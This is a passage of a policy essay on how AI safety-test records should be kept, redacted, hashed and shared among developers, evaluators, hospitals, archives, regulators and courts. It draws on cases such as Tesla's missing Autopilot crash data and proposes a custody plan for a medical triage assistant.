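Opening or closing a whole archive would serve most of these people badly. A California judge took a more careful approach on 3 December 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI wanted to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" and ordered the release of most of the logs. She held back the parts about weapons and explosives and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow way to file them under seal.

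Evaluators could plan a similar division before anyone sues. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. An archive of old tests also has to serve customers, researchers and courts:

| Reader | What they get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including patients | Summary: the report, the index, and a list of what is missing and why | None |
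| Hospitals and integrators | Summary, with redacted transcripts of relevant failures | No passing on of test items |
| Researchers | Redacted transcripts; supervised reading of the originals if the redactions affect their question | Vetting and a confidentiality agreement |
| The developer of the tested model | Redacted transcripts, without private questions and answers | No use in training |
| Experts in a lawsuit | Full copy of the relevant transcripts; supervised reading of the most sensitive parts | A court's confidentiality order |
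| Regulators and official incident investigators | Full copy; supervised reading of weapons material | Legal authority and secure storage |

The rules should depend on the content as well as the reader. A medical triage test contains little that would help a criminal, so the patient's expert could safely take a full copy of the 200 relevant transcripts. For a test about biological weapons, perhaps no one outside government should get more than a supervised reading.

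In a supervised reading, the reader views the files on the custodian's equipment and can't take them away. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards from other industries that would suit this arrangement, including document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and a record of which files each person opened. Readers should be able to run their own searches, because someone who sees only the files the custodian picked can't tell whether it picked the right ones. They should also be able to take notes, which should be checked for dangerous details before the reader leaves.

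Redactions also need rules, and the Commission's 2026 regulation is a good model. A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify each passage, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The regulation also lets a few named outside lawyers and experts read documents in full when the company under investigation can see only redacted copies. A developer and an independent evaluator could use the same arrangement to settle a dispute over a test without either seeing the other's secrets.

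A redacted transcript no longer matches the hash of the original, so a reader can't use that hash to check whether anything else was changed. The evaluator can prevent this problem on the day of the test by adding a random string to each message, hashing each one separately, and building the tree from those hashes. The custodian can then replace a secret message with its hash and still prove that the other messages are unchanged.

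## Who should hold which records?

Rules about who may read the records of an old test are useless if nobody kept them, or if the only holder is unwilling to look for them. Six kinds of holder could keep the evidence: the developer, the outside evaluator, the integrator, the deployer, a regulator, or an independent archive, such as a university library or an escrow company. Each has a serious weakness, so it makes sense to give different records to different holders.

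### Tesla's missing crash data

The simplest plan would be to leave all the evidence with the developer, which already has much of it. A lawsuit against the carmaker Tesla shows how this can go wrong, although the case concerned data from a crash rather than a safety test.

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla, which had the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

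After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected. Electrek (2025), a trade news site, reports that one car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log, but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. It had searched for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, and found neither.

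The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot. The experts also found that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had held a copy since then.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case against the company as a penalty. She refused in April 2025. She wasn't persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, but she found the company negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

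That August a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. It complained that Bloom had ruled the missing data irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

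If Bloom is right, this happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Tesla had the file, searched for it badly and told a court that it had nothing more. The plaintiffs could show otherwise only because the police had kept the hardware for more than five years. AI developers can lose track of files too, as Anthropic did when its first search in 2026 missed a set of transcripts. A second copy held by an outsider would also have protected Tesla, because accusing the company of a cover-up would have been much harder if the outsider had supplied the snapshot in 2023.

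Another Florida case involved actual test records. Electrek reports that the judge found Tesla had violated a November 2023 order to produce documents about driving over speed bumps and uneven surfaces. Tesla's lawyer had told the court that the company had produced them all.

### Six possible custodians

The ratings below are rough judgements for a test like the 10,000-run triage evaluation, whose evidence might have to last 15 years.

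| Custodian | Independence | Survival | Security | Technical competence | Cost | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Poor | Good if large | Good | Excellent | Low | Good for regulators, slow for patients |
| Outside evaluator | Good, with some dependence on developers | Poor | Mixed | Excellent | High for a non-profit | Uncertain |
| Integrator | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Good for its own product | Moderate | Good while it exists |
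| Deployer | Mixed | Good for a hospital | Mixed | Poor | Moderate | Good |
| Regulator | Good | Excellent | Good | Mixed | Public money | Good for officials, poor for others |
| Independent archive | Good | Good with a standby | Depends on its design | Poor at first | A new expense | Good if agreed in advance |

A large **developer** can store hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it is usually the only party that can run the old model. But it makes money if the model looks safe. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes an expert report to California's government that warned, with the tobacco industry in mind, that "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence". It's reasonable to let a developer keep the evidence as long as someone else also has a copy.

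An **outside evaluator** understands its own test better than anyone and can keep private questions away from developers. But it may be small and depend on grants and developers' goodwill. METR's two security incidents show that even a specialist can make mistakes. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working for several developers could accidentally pass on what it has learned about one to another, and a large archive of everyone's transcripts would make that easier.

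The **integrator** is often the only party that tests the finished product, and EU law already requires it to keep test logs for ten years. But it may be a twenty-person company that closes after five years, and those logs could cause it to lose a lawsuit.

A **deployer** such as a hospital is a better custodian than it may seem, because hospitals last for decades and know how to look after confidential records. But its staff probably can't tell whether a folder of transcripts is complete. The Post Office had this problem when it relied on Fujitsu's description of the error log. The hospital may also be a defendant, so someone else should be able to confirm that its copy is unaltered.

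A **regulator** is the most likely of the six to exist in 2042, and it can compel companies to cooperate. But EU authorities have to delete what they no longer need, and a patient may never get to see what they hold. Some governments also buy AI or run their own evaluations. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic might not consider every government agency neutral enough to hold its secrets. Regulators are best suited to keeping material that is too dangerous for anyone else to hold.

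An **independent archive** would have nothing to gain from a good or bad result. But it would know little about the tests at first, someone would have to pay for it, and its collection would attract thieves. Formal independence is also not enough. Arthur Andersen was Enron's outside auditor, and it shredded Enron documents. The archive's income shouldn't depend on any one developer, and it shouldn't be able to delete a record early without outside approval.

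### What researchers have proposed

Recent proposals concentrate on what outsiders should be able to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent experts to audit leading developers with deep access to private information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and their recommended starting point for the most capable AI in general.
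- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's statements. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

The eight principles in Brundage and colleagues' executive summary cover access, independence and clear reporting, among other things, but not who keeps the evidence after the audit. Who keeps it probably limits how much assurance an audit can provide, because an auditor could hardly rule out deception if the company had the only copy of the records and chose which ones to show. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit finding to lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold. The evidence should be kept after the finding lapses, because a court may want to know what the developer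 could have learned from it at the time.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes a division of labour in which companies manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims. According to the report, California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials can check an old claim only if the records still exist, and SB 53's one retention rule for safety information covers only what a developer redacts from its published documents.

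Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about it. The highest level gives full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it. An archive should record which level the evaluator had, because a model that looks safe from its answers can look worse when its internals are examined. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the test. The developer would then have to preserve the version that was tested and keep it usable.

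Ku and Siddiqui come closer to an archive with their optional "Verification-Time Preservation Package". They designed it for decisions that a company makes with a model, such as whether to approve an application. It specifies what to record when the decision is made, what a separate verifier could confirm later, and what to preserve in case the model becomes unavailable. An evaluator could adapt it to safety tests, but it mainly covers what to preserve, not which organisation should preserve it.

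*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to proposing a retention rule. It suggests that developers keep complete logs of agents' activity for a default period, and longer if the logs are needed for an investigation. It also suggests restricting who can use zero data retention. These logs come from agents in everyday use. Applying the same restriction to outside evaluators would be a mistake, because they need to keep their test questions from developers.

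*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a work on AI agents, recommends basing retention and access on what each role needs. For example, a developer may need a detailed record of errors, while a person affected by an action needs to know what happened to them, who was responsible and how to get redress. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a way to record joint work by people and AI agents, and recommends hashes, references and encrypted storage over extra copies of sensitive content.

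To turn these ideas into a custody plan, someone has to name a holder and an end date for each record, and a successor in case the holder disappears.

### A division for the triage assistant

The plan below is inferred from the failures at Theranos, Fujitsu and Tesla, and from the rules in other industries. It calls for two full copies of the most important test records, held under separate control. Where a second full copy would be too sensitive, another party holds a hash of the records instead.

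| Record | Full copy | Second copy or hash | Keep until | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test from 2027: tasks, answers, code, settings, transcripts and marks | Independent archive | Evaluator has a second copy; developer has only hashes | 2042 | Standby archive; another evaluator |
| Snapshots of the 2027 and 2029 models | Developer | Archive has hashes | 2042 | A government body with secure facilities |
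| Developer's own medical tests | Developer | Archive has a sealed copy | 2042 | Archive |
| Integrator's tests (including the 2029 test), version list and fault log | Integrator | Hospital has a copy; archive has the trade secrets, sealed, and a hash of the rest | March 2041 | Hospital |
| Exchanges that form part of a patient's record | Hospital | Integrator has hashes at most | End of the period for patient records | Whoever takes over the hospital's patient records |
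| Other everyday logs | Hospital or integrator, whichever runs the servers | Nobody | At least six months, then a fixed deletion date | The new operator |
| Published report and public index | Archive | Evaluator, developer and regulator | No end date | Standby archive |

The 2042 date comes from the 15-year escrow deposit, and March 2041 is ten years after the hospital stops using the assistant. If the hospital kept using it until 2040, both dates should move to 2050. A lawsuit or investigation should suspend deletion. These periods would be too short for a product whose injuries can take decades to appear, such as software that plans radiation treatment. The EU's 25-year limit on claims would be a better guide for such a product.

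The developer would keep only hashes of the outside test because a full copy would reveal the evaluator's private questions. It would compute the hashes on its own servers during the test, so they would also serve as the separate record that Zhao recommends for checking whether a log is complete. This check would not catch events missing from both records.

The regulator gets only the report and the index. A triage test isn't dangerous enough to justify giving the government a copy of the other records, and the regulator can demand them in an investigation.

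Keeping a second copy in an archive makes the transcripts much less likely to be lost. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of losing its copy before 2035 and the archive has a 5% chance, the chance of losing both is 2.5%, provided the two risks are independent. They wouldn't be independent if both organisations rented storage from the same cloud company, so the archive should ask where the evaluator keeps its files.

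#### March 2031: the supply contract ends

The hospital and the integrator delete each other's data, as their contract requires, but the contract exempts the records in the plan. The hospital received its copy of the 2029 test when the integrator switched models, so it doesn't have to ask a departing supplier for one. Before the integrator's staff move on to other work, someone at the hospital should open the copy and check it against the archive's hash.

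#### 2032: the evaluator closes

One of the two full copies is lost with the evaluator's account. The archive sends a new copy to the successor evaluator, which takes over explaining the test. If no evaluator wants the role, the standby archive should take the files. An expert could still read them in 2035 but might struggle to understand why the evaluator marked a difficult case as it did.

#### 2035: the patient sues

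The version list shows that the advice came from the newer model, so the patient's expert examines the 2029 test. If the integrator has closed, the hospital still has its copy. The hospital might now be a defendant, but the archive's hash would show whether anyone had changed the files.

The expert needs the developer to load the 2029 snapshot to ask that model new questions. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because it depends on a company that could be liable. The developer should promise in advance both to keep the snapshot and to run it for a court. If the developer had closed, the government body might have the model's weights but not the software or staff to run them.

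### Would long retention discourage frank testing?

A company's lawyers may see every transcript as a possible trial exhibit. If the company has to keep transcripts for 15 years, its lawyers might advise staff to run fewer tests, avoid difficult questions or discuss bad results only by phone, and the tests it keeps on record could then reveal little.

The Tesla case shows that the fear has some basis. The plaintiffs argued that the car's logs would help them prove its radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. If Tesla had stored less data, they would have had less evidence to use.

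A duty to keep records can discourage testing, but only tests that a company is free to skip. Regulators and large customers can require a minimum set of tests, including some designed by outsiders. A common retention period also gives companies less reason to delete records, because keeping them no longer puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. Missing evidence can also hurt a company in court. Tesla believes the argument about its missing data greatly harmed it with the jury, and under the EU's new liability rules a court must presume a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has.

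Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" to protect good-faith safety research and auditing that follows established best practices. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which an injured person can't get compensation from anyone. A safe harbor for stored tests could bar punitive damages only if the company found a flaw, recorded it honestly and promptly tried to fix it. The injured person could still use the test to prove that the product was defective and claim ordinary compensation.

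The objection is more persuasive for exploratory tests, where researchers try out half-formed ideas. Two years might be enough for those. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident about seven months later, so a two-year period would have preserved that transcript. To stop companies from relabelling embarrassing tests as exploratory, the rule could require them to register, before a test starts, whether they will rely on its results for a release or a sale. If they later relied on an exploratory test, the full period would apply to it.

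### The burden on small firms

Storage costs are trivial for a test like this, but staff time isn't. Suppose the triage firm spends three days on its first deposit and one day on each later one, because it can reuse the same export script. If it changed models every six months from January 2028 until the contract ended in March 2031, it would make seven deposits. The nine days of work would cost $7,200 at an assumed $800 a day, plus the archive's fees. A company of twenty people could afford this for one product, but might struggle if every hospital wanted a different format.

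SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would be a poor way to decide who must keep evaluation evidence. Lawmakers often use size thresholds to protect small companies, but this one would exempt the triage firm, whose product can injure a patient however small the company is.

It would be better to base the duty on what the product does. A 15-year archive is necessary for a tool that sorts emergency patients, but not for one that rewrites marketing emails. A standard file format and free export software would also help small firms, which could let the hospital or the archive store the records. For a minor update, the firm could deposit only the tests it reran, but switching to a new model should always require a full deposit.

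### Who should pay?

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for their income, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. An archive could have the same conflict of interest if the developer funding it could stop paying after a bad result.

For outside tests, the large developers should pay into a common fund, as in the escrow plan. The fund should pay for each deposit in full at the start, because by year eight the evaluator may be bankrupt or the developer may be offended and refuse to pay. Contributions could be based on revenue, so that developers wouldn't pay more for archiving if their models were tested more often.

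The integrator should pay to archive its own tests and include the cost in its price. The hospital would then pay part of that cost, which is fair because it benefits from being able to investigate. The government should use public money to store dangerous material and any model weights it takes over from a failed developer.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strict rules for areas such as health and defence. A public hospital could add the custody plan to its tender. Every bidder would then have to include the plan's cost in its bid, so a careful firm wouldn't lose the contract to a cheaper one that planned to delete everything.

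Retrieving old evidence costs money too, and a patient with a modest claim might be unable to justify a charge like Fujitsu's for audit data. The archive should charge nothing for a first search in an injury case and recover its costs from the fund. Insurers and other companies with a commercial interest could pay the full price. If a search costs more because a company mislaid its records, a court can make that company pay, as Bloom did with Tesla.
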